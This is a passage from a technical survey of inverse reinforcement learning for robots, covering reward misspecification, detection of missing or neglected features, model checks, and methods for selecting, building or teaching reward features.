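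Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong Boltzmann model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how wrong the model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward gets worse. They studied learners with unlimited data that apply the Boltzmann formula to each action. Such a learner finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes, whatever the exact probabilities. For the learner to rank all policies correctly, the demonstrator must follow the Boltzmann formula, though the learner can be wrong about β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no departure from that assumption.

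These guarantees hold only if some reward the learner can represent reproduces the behaviour exactly. A learner with four features often can't represent such a reward.

A wrong model can also fit the behaviour perfectly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured errors on a scale from 0, where the learned and true rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They proved that a tiny mistake about the discount factor can cause an error of 0.5 or more.

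Because of potential shaping, a learner that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can infer a cost far from the true one without any sign of the error in the fit. Suppose two demonstrators discount at 0.91 and their costs differ by η(s) − 0.91η(s′), where η is a function of the state. They behave identically. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 can cancel only η(s) − 0.90η(s′), which leaves the costs differing by 0.01η(s′), and η can be arbitrarily large. The learner infers a single cost from the shared behaviour, so when η is large, that cost can't be close to both.

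These are worst cases for learners that can represent any reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards could rule some of them out. Four cup features that pass the rank test described earlier contain no shaping term for the demonstrator's discount factor, so this example couldn't arise with them.

### When flexible features hide the fault

A learner with a separate reward for every transition never fits badly. Skalse and Abate point out in a footnote to their 2023 paper that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, there is a reward for which the Boltzmann model predicts exactly that policy. Low confidence can therefore reveal a missing feature only when the learner's features are too few to reproduce its effects.

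Even two features can be too many to reveal that the real reason for the behaviour is missing, if the demonstrator has only three paths. Suppose the person always sits in the same chair, and the demonstrator takes A on 80% of runs and B and C on 10% each, only to avoid the chair. Weights of −0.69 on the table and −1.39 on the laptop reproduce these frequencies exactly. Scaling the weights to length 1 gives β = 1.55, the same confidence as for the demonstrator who really cared about the table and the laptop. The only clue to the error is that the negative weights imply a demonstrator who likes cups high up and close to laptops.

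Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues expect that with richer feature sets, it will take many more demonstrations, in more varied situations, to show that no single weighting can explain them all. Moving the chair would help, because the demonstrator would change paths while the table and laptop totals stayed the same, and no weighting could predict both sets of choices.

### How much information is missing?

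Behaviour can also look erratic because the records are incomplete, which is the assumption behind the discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust survey. The doctors in the earlier hospital example seemed to make mistakes only because nobody had recorded blood pressure.

Benac and colleagues turn this into a measurement. They assume that the experts acted almost optimally, and look for the smallest change to the reward that would make the recorded actions look that way. Their method has two phases. The first fits an ordinary reward r(x, a) to the recorded states x and actions a. The second freezes that reward and gives each trajectory n its own adjustments:

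r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) z_{n,k,a}

Each μₖ is a location among the recorded states, and κ is 1 there and falls to 0 farther away. The numbers z raise or lower the reward of action a near that location, for that trajectory only. A penalty keeps them small, and the average sum of their absolute values measures how much information may be missing.

| Data available to the learner | Actions matched before adjustment | Actions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
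|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden factor behind two choices | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent hidden factors | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer, all but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
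| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

(The navigation percentages cover only the areas where the hidden information mattered.)

The improved matching is weak evidence by itself, because the second phase fits the adjustments to the same actions it then matches, with 120 adjustable numbers for each patient's stay in the intensive care data. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. One hidden factor requires about the same adjustment whether it affects one choice or two, while two independent factors require more than twice as much. Adding variables that hardly predict treatment barely changes the size.

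The adjustments also show where information is missing. When the learner in the cancer simulation had only the time, the ordinary reward predicted badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed large adjustments near those months. This could help a designer decide when to look for an unrecorded measurement, though the method can't identify it. The method also can't show that the doctors were right. It would treat any mistakes they made as missing information too, so Benac and colleagues recommend this interpretation only for people who trust the experts more than the records.

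### Checking a fitted model

The simplest general check is to simulate behaviour from the fitted model and compare it with the demonstrations. In a *posterior predictive check*, the designer draws many weight vectors from the posterior, simulates a full set of demonstrations with each, and checks whether the real set would stand out among them. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017) advises comparing quantities that are unrelated to the fitted parameters, because the model has already been fitted to the same data.

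This advice matters especially for maximum entropy, which matches the average of every listed feature by construction. When the designer forgot the laptop, the fitted model matched the average table total exactly but predicted path B on 34% of runs instead of 60%. If B accounts for 12 of 20 real runs, fewer than 2% of 20-run sets simulated with the fitted weight contain at least 12. A designer who doesn't suspect the laptop can still compare real and simulated runs on the cup's sideways position, its highest point or the time it takes to pass the middle of the table. *A model of inter-organizational network formation* (2021) applies the same rule to networks by testing its model on patterns left out of the agents' payoffs.

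*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) simulates 2,000 data sets from the posterior and compares three averages with those of the real participants: how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. The model passes on an average if more than 97.5% of the simulations come within 0.05 of the real value, and fails if fewer than 2.5% do. Otherwise, the result is undecided. The margin of 0.05 is a judgement about what matters in that experiment. For a robot carrying coffee, a difference of a few centimetres might matter near a laptop and nowhere else. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that there is no general rule for choosing checks, or for deciding when a failure means that the model has to change.

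*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) cautions that passing such a check doesn't prove the posterior correct. The weights inferred from the demonstrator who avoided the chair would pass any check based on how often the demonstrator took each path, but their signs would still be wrong. Designers should therefore look at the signs and relative sizes of the weights as well as the predictions.

Comparing the linear cost with a second model can help locate the fault. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) recommends confirming that a model predicts behaviour accurately before interpreting its preferences, and compares its own model with neural networks that simply copy the demonstrator's actions. A designer can give such a network the raw positions of everything in the room, then test it and the linear cost on new runs. If the network predicts much better, the records contain something that the features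 or the assumed model of behaviour don't capture. If both predict equally badly, the likelier causes are noise, unrecorded information or too little data to train the network.

Splitting the demonstrations into groups takes less work and is sometimes enough to answer the question. In the 30 runs at the start of this section, the demonstrator seemed to choose at random. Sorting the runs by where the person stood would show that the demonstrator took A in all ten runs with the person in one place, B in all ten with the person in another, and C in all ten with the person in a third. A random chooser would almost never produce that pattern, but the designer can find it only if someone recorded where the person was.

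## When demonstrations say too little about a known feature

A demonstrator can care about a feature on the designer's list even though the demonstrations show little sign of it. For example, someone concentrating on guiding a heavy robot arm while keeping a cup level, low and away from a person can easily forget to keep it away from a laptop too. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker and colleagues call such a feature *underspecified*. Their method looks for these features, tells the demonstrator what they are and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

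### Not caring and not attending

The noisily rational model normally has a single β for the whole cost. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(ξ))

Here θᵢ is how much the demonstrator cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how reliably they acted on that concern. Only their product affects behaviour, so a laptop weight of 2 with a β of 0.05 predicts the same demonstrations as a laptop weight of 0.1 with a β of 1. This ambiguity affects only the overall scale of the weights when all features share a single β, but it can change which path has the lowest cost when each feature has its own.

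In the fitting example, the table and laptop totals are (1, 3) for path A, (2, 1) for path B and (4, 0) for path C. Suppose the demonstrator weights both features at 1.10 but attends only to the table. They take A on 73% of runs, B on 24% and C on 3%, just as someone who didn't care about the laptop would. Maximum entropy therefore fits a laptop weight of zero, and the robot takes A, although B is best under the demonstrator's actual weights.

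This model treats inattention as a smaller weight, which isn't always accurate. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice and so doesn't expect the car to slip. They then fitted a standard model that could add a reward for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and discount factor. The fitted driver behaved more randomly than the original and largely avoided an ice patch that the original often crossed. The inattention had changed what the driver expected, and no reward in the model could reproduce that.

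### Judging attention from the spread

Merker and colleagues assume that a feature varies little across demonstrations when the demonstrator attends to it, and varies widely when they don't. Since features differ in how much they naturally vary, the method compares each variance with simulated ones:

1. For every subset of the features, simulate a demonstrator who attends to that subset and ignores the rest, and record 20 trajectories.
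2. Draw ten of the 20 at random, compute each feature's variance, and repeat 500 times.
3. For each feature, fit one distribution to the variances from demonstrators who attended to it and another to the variances from those who didn't.
4. Compute each feature's variance across the real demonstrations, and find the set of neglected features that makes these variances most probable.

Suppose the laptop feature's variance averages 0.01 with attention and 0.04 without, and follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom in both cases. An observed variance of 0.03 is then about 49 times as probable without attention as with it. A variance of 0.02 is only 1.7 times as probable, so the method could easily get that case wrong.

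Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, so a robot that relied on variance alone would ask about the distance to a fork. Merker and colleagues therefore ask a language model, GPT-5.2, whether "a typical human" would expect trouble if the robot ignored a given feature. They instruct the model to reject the feature when the answer is unclear. With four useful features and four distractors, rejecting the distractors cuts the number of possible feature sets from 256 to 16. But the demonstrator may not be typical. The filter will probably remove the distance to the bowl on the table, and then the robot will never ask about it, even if the bowl is an heirloom. The robot also can't ask about the vase if no feature measures it.

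The scene can also cause low variance. If a person sits so far away that every path keeps about the same distance from them, the distance feature has almost no variance, and the method is likely to treat it as well covered. Merker and colleagues list this kind of poor coverage among the causes of underspecification, but a test that looks for high variance will tend to miss it. Running the simulations in the same scene would help, because the feature would then have almost no variance with or without attention, and the comparison would favour neither explanation. Habit can also mislead the method, since someone who always takes the shortest route past the laptop without thinking about it produces low variance.

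Correlated features are harder to handle. In the three-path example, the laptop total has a variance of 0.96 when the demonstrator attends to both features and 0.89 when they ignore the laptop. Ignoring the laptop lowers the variance slightly because a demonstrator who attends only to the table usually takes A, which also fixes the laptop total. Merker and colleagues assume that the variances are independent given which features the demonstrator attended to, but acknowledge that real features are often correlated.

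They also treat attention as either on or off. Economists have used similar models for survey respondents who seem to ignore part of a question. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, studied 368 British commuters who chose between trips that differed in fare, travel time, crowding and delays. A model that gave the fare the same weight for everyone who didn't ignore it implied that 44% ignored it. When Hess and colleagues let the weight vary from person to person, the estimate fell to zero. Many of the 44% probably cared about the fare, but less than other people did. A robot that mistakes a weak preference for inattention asks an unnecessary question, and it may also discard good evidence that the preference is weak.

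### New demonstrations and separate β values

After choosing a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, the robot tells the demonstrator that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. The learner then fits one weight vector to the old and new demonstrations together, with different β values for each set. For the laptop feature, β is low in the old set and high in the new one, and the reverse is true for the other features.

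Suppose the demonstrator in the three-path example now attends only to the laptop, and so takes A on 3% of runs, B on 24% and C on 73%. If β is 1 for the feature the demonstrator attended to and 0 for the other, the first set of demonstrations determines the table weight and this second set determines the laptop weight. The fit recovers 1.10 for both weights, and the robot takes B.

With a single β, the new demonstrations can do harm. If the two sets are the same size, the pooled shares are 38% for A, 24% for B and 38% for C. B is now the least popular path, so the best fit is −0.44 for both features, and the robot takes A or C. The demonstrator has separately shown that they want the cup low and away from the laptop, but the learner infers the opposite of both.

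Merker and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated arm. Each simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the four cup features, followed by up to five targeted ones. The learner's score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories ranked highest by its learned reward, divided by the range of true rewards in the test set. When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, the method outscored requests about random features in all four cases and came close to a learner given the neglected feature. Its advantage varied more when two features were neglected. When the neglected feature was height above the table, scores were high from the start, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. The simulated demonstrators followed the same formula as the learner, so these results show only how the method performs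 when its model of attention is correct.

### What the explanations changed

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person demonstrated two tasks, three times each, for every kind of request.

| Request | β values in the refit | Change in score |
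|---|---|---|
| No guidance | One for all features | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot | One for all features | −0.016 |
| Feature named | Separate | 0.021 |
| Feature named | One for all features | −0.017 |

A change of 1 would equal the whole range of true rewards in the test set. Naming the feature and using separate β values improved the score by about 2% of that range. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse, so the gap between them and this one was about 4% of the range. The difference was statistically clear (p < 0.001), but an owner might not notice it in the robot's behaviour.

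The last row uses the same demonstrations as the row above it, so the separate β values account for the whole difference. When Merker and colleagues used separate β values for all three kinds of request, the remaining differences still favoured explanations but were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the refit, not from more informative movements. But the refit has to assume which feature the person attended to, and the explanation gives the learner a reason for that assumption. People who had only watched the robot's path often picked the wrong feature to correct.

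The researchers in this study chose the neglected feature and the robot always named it correctly, so they didn't test whether neglect can be detected from the variances of real demonstrations. Participants reported similar workloads for all three requests. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

Naming the laptop barely changed the average distance people kept between it and the mug, but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137. Some people showed a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could. A linear cost on distance can represent a preference for staying as far away as possible, but not one for a particular working distance, which needs a feature with a preferred value.

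### Asking people to compare paths

*Asking Smarter Questions*, the October 2026 follow-up by Merker and colleagues, replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons, in which the robot shows two trajectories and asks which one the person prefers. The method takes a Gaussian approximation of what the demonstrations imply about the weights and edits it to form a prior. It leaves the approximation unchanged for well-covered features. For underspecified features, it makes the prior flat to remove the misleading evidence. For irrelevant features, it uses a narrow prior centred on zero, which is narrower the more consistently a language model labels the feature irrelevant over ten queries.

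The robot then asks the question with the highest expected *information gain*, the average reduction in its uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. Suppose the table weight is known to be 1, the laptop weight is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and β is 1.

| First path compared with the second | Chance of choosing the first if the laptop weight is 0 | Chance if it is 2 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
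| Table total 4 lower | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| Laptop total 4 lower | 50% | Over 99.9% | 0.31 bits |
| Laptop total 4 lower, table total 4 higher | 2% | 98% | 0.87 bits |

The first question is useless because the answer doesn't depend on the unknown weight. The third is best because it makes the person trade the laptop off against a feature whose weight is already known.

In simulations of the cup task and a similar task near a stove, the edited prior beat a standard one by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The 30.8% figure that the paper highlights is the largest single gap, which occurred after four questions in the stove scene when the demonstrations had neglected two features. But if the robot wrongly flags a well-covered feature, it discards good evidence and has a worse reward until the person's answers replace that evidence.

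The robot can also tell the person to focus on the underspecified feature when comparing paths. In the example, someone who follows that instruction literally will ignore the table, so the third question will yield only 0.31 bits. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the score later declined for a related reason. The answers kept increasing the weight on the named feature without showing how to balance it against the others, and because the weight vector had a maximum length of 1, the other weights shrank.

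Another 12 people answered ten questions in each of two cup tasks, with and without the edited prior and the explanations. The edited prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them worked best. Explanations also lowered the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. Physical demand averaged 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the earlier group, who had guided the arm after an explanation. The difference in overall workload between the two groups was not significant. In both studies, the initial demonstrations were simulated and the robot already knew which features they neglected, so neither study shows how well the complete method works when a real person has overlooked a feature.

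A robot can also direct attention to a feature without naming it, by showing two paths that are equal on some of the other features. In *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) tested this with Australians who chose between descriptions of health problems. When two of the five attributes were the same in both options, the estimated share of people who considered all five rose from 22–28% to 28–54%, depending on the design. These estimates come from the kind of on-or-off model that Hess and colleagues criticise, so the shares themselves may be too low.

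### Does naming a feature create the concern?

Someone who has never worried about the laptop may start steering around it because the robot asked about it. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes a large body of research in which people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. The refit makes this a serious problem because it gives the old demonstrations little weight on the feature the robot asked about. If those demonstrations varied because the person was indifferent to the feature, the learner discards most of the evidence of that indifference and relies on behaviour that the request may have produced.

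The evidence is mixed on how much asking people questions changes their behaviour or later answers. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people what they intend to do has a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation, on what they later do. The effect was larger for socially desirable behaviour, which probably includes being careful with other people's laptops. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording a question about two trajectories could change people's answers, though the effect was significant only in some settings. But *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) compared people who had answered a language model's questions with people who had written down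 their preferences unaided, and found no shift in their later answers.

The two robot studies can't settle the matter, because the researchers told every participant at the start to keep the mug away from both the laptop and people. This was a sensible way to isolate attention, but it excluded the possibility that some participants were indifferent to a feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. Showing people the range of possible paths beforehand might also help. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, found that drawing attention to one attribute of a product influenced people's choices less if they had already seen the attribute levels.

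A designer could also include a control question about a feature almost nobody cares about, such as the distance to the apple. If people keep as far from the apple as from the laptop, the request itself is probably causing much of the behaviour.

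## Selecting, constructing and teaching features

Targeted demonstrations and comparisons can correct the weight of an existing feature, but they can't make the cost account for a vase that no feature measures. That requires changing the feature set. An algorithm can select features from a large pool, build them from simpler parts or derive them from the demonstrator's policy, and a person can teach the robot a feature directly. The cost is still a weighted sum in each case, but some of the resulting features are much easier to interpret than others.

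### Selecting from a pool of polynomials

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their pool of candidate features from the state. For a state described by d numbers, the candidates are those numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, for a total of d + d(d + 1)/2. A state of 27 numbers gives 405 candidates.

The squares and products let the learner match the demonstrator's variances and covariances as well as its averages. The variance of x is E[x²] − E[x]², so a policy that matches the averages of x and x² also matches the variance. Similarly, a policy that matches the averages of x, y and xy also matches the covariance of x and y.

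To choose among the candidates, Baimukashev and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, which implies

log P(ξ) = −θ·Φ(ξ) − log Z

Since log Z is the same for every trajectory, a feature with a large weight should help to predict how probable a trajectory is. The selection has four steps:

1. Estimate how common each state is by placing a small bell curve on every demonstrated state and adding the curves up.
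2. Multiply these estimates along each trajectory to get its probability.
3. Score each candidate by how well a straight line through its trajectory totals predicts the log-probabilities.
4. Keep the highest-scoring candidates, and fit their weights with maximum entropy.

The score is the F-statistic from ordinary regression. For 200 trajectories it equals 198r²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 scores 66 and one of 0.1 scores 2.

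This procedure is fast but crude. Step 2 treats a common state as a preferred one, even if every path to the goal has to pass through it. Step 3 evaluates one candidate at a time, so it can keep two nearly identical features and miss one that is informative only in combination with another. If every demonstration keeps the cup perfectly upright, the uprightness total never varies and can't predict anything, so the method would drop it even though keeping the cup upright may be the demonstrator's main concern.

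Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a set height. Policies trained on the true rewards supplied 100 or 200 demonstrations per task. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs, where higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | Pole on cart | Two-link arm |
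|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| Whole pool | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected from the pool | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Selecting features clearly beat using the whole pool only on the cart. In the other two tasks the scores were almost equal, although the selected features reproduced the expert's distribution of states more closely. The two-link arm loses one point per step until it reaches the required height, so its score implies that it took nearly twice as long as the benchmark. With the hand-picked features it never reached that height, but Baimukashev and colleagues picked those features themselves, and a specialist might have chosen better ones.

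The designer still supplies the state description, the degree of the polynomials and the number of features to keep. Quadratics would be a poor choice for the laptop, because a negative weight on squared distance rewards moving from 2.0 to 2.1 metres about 14 times as much as moving from 0.1 to 0.2. No polynomial can express a penalty that stops at 0.3 metres. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest adding other candidates, including radial basis functions, which fade with distance from a centre and would suit the laptop better.

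*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also automatically selects a small set of state features for control tasks with many state variables.

### Building combinations from simple components

Including every product of two features produces many useless candidates. Levine and colleagues add a combination only when they need it to explain the demonstrations. The designer supplies simple components, such as whether the cup is over the laptop and whether it is tilted. The algorithm joins them into conjunctions, such as "over the laptop and tilted", by alternating between two phases:

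- The optimisation phase looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal while staying as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
- The fitting phase approximates that reward with a regression tree, which divides the states by one component at a time and gives each final group a single value. Each group becomes a feature for the next round.

Suppose a demonstrator carries level cups straight over the laptop but takes tilted cups around it. The optimisation phase might assign a cost of 4 to a tilted cup over the laptop and 0 to everything else. If the tree divides the states only by whether the cup is over the laptop, and the cup is tilted in half of the states where it is, the average cost of those states is 2. A robot with this cost might take even a level cup around the laptop, unlike the demonstrator, so the tree divides that group again by tilt. The three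 resulting features are easy to understand: away from the laptop, over it and level, and over it and tilted.

Levine and colleagues tested the method on the outlaw driver, who speeds except near police, and on a lawful driver, who doesn't speed in the right-hand lane. They later added a comparison with a boosting method, which constructs features by training decision trees to tell the demonstrated path from the path that is optimal under the current reward. In the table, the feature gap is the distance between the learned policy's feature expectations and the driver's.

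| Method | Lawful: actions mispredicted | Lawful: feature gap | Outlaw: actions mispredicted | Outlaw: feature gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 22.9% | 0.025 | 24.2% | 0.027 |
| Boosting, from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 24.8% | 0.073 |
| Boosting, from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 26.7% | 0.090 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 27.2% | 0.096 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 39.3% | 0.164 |
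| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 41.4% | 0.184 |

The conjunctions reduced the feature gap to about a quarter of that for maximum-margin planning, but still mispredicted almost a quarter of the actions. Many individual actions probably make little difference to the driving style.

Boosting that started from all the features did no better than maximum-margin planning, because it can't discard irrelevant ones. Starting from one relevant speed feature helped, but the learned outlaw still sped near police. Levine and colleagues attribute the speeding to the decision trees, which compare only two paths, whereas the optimisation phase of their own method takes every state into account.

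The method considers every state, which requires a model of the dynamics and repeated planning, so it suits problems with a manageable number of discrete states. Choi and Kim developed a Bayesian version that also builds conjunctions, and reported that it accurately predicted taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS records. Neither version can build a conjunction that detects the vase if none of the component features detects it.

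### Deriving features from the demonstrator's policy

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without components. They first fit a policy π with adjustable parameters to the demonstrations. If that policy is optimal, a tiny change in any parameter can't improve its expected reward, so

Σ d(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a) = 0

where the sum runs over states and actions. Here d(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the long-run reward that follows. The condition is linear in Q, so standard linear algebra yields a set of basis functions for every Q that satisfies it. Subtracting the demonstrator's average value in each state turns these into reward features.

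For example, suppose a demonstrator picks the cup's height h from a bell curve centred on 0.2 metres. The cost (h − 0.2)² satisfies the condition, because a tiny shift of the centre leaves the expected cost unchanged. The cost −(h − 0.2)² also satisfies it, although it makes 0.2 metres the worst possible centre. Metelli and colleagues therefore add a second step that uses the curvature to reject functions like the second and favour those that most heavily penalise departures from the demonstrator's policy.

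The designer has to choose the family of policies, and the method fails if that family is very flexible. If every action in every state has its own adjustable probability, and the demonstrator sometimes takes each action, the only rewards that pass the method's test are those that make all actions equally good.

In a simulated taxi task with 100 demonstrations, a learner improved faster with the recovered reward than with the true one. In a second task, a car had to climb a hill, and the demonstrator acted at random 10% of the time. With 20 demonstrations, the recovered reward again led to faster learning than the true one, and to a better policy than copying the demonstrator. Learning is fast because the recovered reward gives immediate feedback on how each action compares with the demonstrator's average. But that comparison depends on the original dynamics, so the reward may not carry over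 to an environment with different dynamics. The reward is also a list of values for visited states and actions, so a designer can't interpret it through features such as "distance from the laptop".

### Teaching one feature at a time

People can often name a concern that the robot has missed. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues let them teach the missing feature with *feature traces*, partial trajectories along which the feature steadily decreases, so nobody has to assign numbers to positions. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop and guides it away until the distance seems safe, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

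A neural network φ then learns the feature from pairs of states. For each state s that comes before s′ in a trace, training increases

P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

A trace of 31 states, the average length in their reward experiments, gives 465 such pairs. Training also pulls the starting values of all the traces together, and likewise their final values, since each trace should run from the feature's highest value to its lowest. A person who wants to start a trace halfway can enter a percentage. Once the network has learned the feature, the robot adds it to the weighted sum and fits its weight from demonstrations or pushes. The robot can also ask for traces when it has low confidence that its features explain a push, and then learn from that push.

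An expert taught six features to a real arm with seven joints. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared the learned features with the intended formulas in 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features, but a feature that penalised positions above two objects, and to a lesser extent between them, needed more. The researchers also had to choose whether to give the network positions or orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations when it received both.

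### Taught features or raw states?

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared this approach with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In the first comparison, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The competing network received the same two features along with 27 position coordinates, and its demonstrations contained more recorded states than the traces did. Teaching the missing feature gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations. The competing network didn't improve steadily with more demonstrations.

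In the second comparison, the robot started with no features, and the true reward depended on one, two or three features. The taught version used up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations, while the competing network used 10 to 30 demonstrations. The taught rewards were again more accurate overall, but the two methods produced equally good paths when only height above the table mattered.

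The true reward in these tests was always a weighted sum of the taught and known features, which favours teaching. Thirty demonstrations is also very few for a neural network. The results support teaching features when data is scarce, but a network with far more demonstrations might do as well.

Twelve people with no experience of the method then gave ten traces for each of three features. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor instead of guiding a real one. Their features were much more accurate than an untrained network and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference. When the robot lacked only one feature, theirs still led to a better reward than the one the competing network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot had to combine several of their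 features, this advantage was no longer reliable.

All participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. An owner who notices that a robot arm is moving badly would first have to work out which feature is missing, then find movements that steadily reduce it. That is easy for closeness to a vase, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues doubt that people would know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort.

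### Learning a feature from comparisons

Someone who can't isolate what the hand-designed features leave out may still be able to say which of two trajectories they prefer. Katz and colleagues keep their four hand-designed driving features and add a fifth, which a neural network computes from the car's lateral position, heading, speed and distance to another car. They train the network and all five weights together to predict which trajectory the person prefers.

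Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions for training and validation, and 75 more for testing. Adding the learned feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-designed features already predicted best. With the hand-designed features alone, the best trajectory was almost identical for nearly all the drivers, but with the learned feature it differed visibly between them.

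If the software contains the same sign error as the printed lane formula, some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from the network compensating for a faulty feature.

The learned feature is also harder to interpret than the other four. For one driver, it combined rewards for driving straight, staying on the road and keeping clear of the other car. These overlap with the hand-designed features, so the weight on the collision feature no longer shows how much that driver cares about collisions. The choice of inputs also matters. With only the distance to the other car, the network couldn't distinguish being ahead from being behind. Adding an input that showed whether the gap was growing revealed that this driver preferred to be ahead.

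### Newer work on changing the feature set

Recent methods can also adjust a feature that is already on the list but matters only in some situations. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses a neural network to reshape each feature according to the rest of the state. For example, being near the laptop might matter a lot when the cup is full and not at all when it is empty. To train the network, people compare two states and choose the one that better respects a single feature, or mark them as equal. If someone marks every distance from a cold stove as equal, the network learns to ignore that distance while the stove is cold. The reward is then a weighted sum of the reshaped features.

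In simulations, this method reached the same accuracy as its competitors with a tenth as many questions about overall preferences, not counting the 100 earlier questions that each method used to learn its features. The simulated people had preferences of exactly the form that the method assumes. In a separate study, 12 real people were able to teach their own contextual preferences. Unlike conjunctions, the method allows gradual changes and doesn't require the designer to list the relevant contexts, but the designer still has to supply the original features.

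*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers both features and weights from expert behaviour by assuming that a few features are enough. In one simulation, it recovered two hidden features, for a home location and a water source, more cleanly than an earlier method, but the researchers used the true features to align the recovered ones. Without that step, the sum and difference of the two features would fit just as well and be much harder to name.

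Sometimes the right repair is to change or remove an existing feature rather than add a new one. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to add a missing feature, broaden one that is too narrow, or remove one that is irrelevant. In small grid tasks, a competing method that could only add features scored 1.00, the best possible, when a feature was missing, but only 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

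These methods give people more ways to change a feature set, but most still need a starting list, as Merker and colleagues' method does.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method to try first | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Few state variables and many varied demonstrations | Selection from polynomials | A state description, a degree and the number of features to keep |
| Known concerns that interact, in a problem small enough to plan repeatedly | Conjunctions | Simple components and a model of the dynamics |
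| Fast learning in the original task matters more than a readable cost | Features derived from the policy | A simple family of policies |
| A person can isolate the missing concern | Feature traces | Suitable inputs and about ten traces per feature |
| A person can choose between trajectories but can't explain why | A feature learned from comparisons | Suitable inputs and about 100 answers |
| A listed feature matters only in some contexts | Comparisons about that feature | The original feature and a state that records the context |

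If the missing feature has an obvious formula, writing it down is usually quicker than any of these methods. For example, a designer who knows the vase's position can reuse the laptop formula. Traces are more useful when the feature's shape is hard to write down, as with a region around a person that extends farther in front than to the sides. A designer with several candidate features and a rough idea of the true weights can use teaching risk to decide which to add first.

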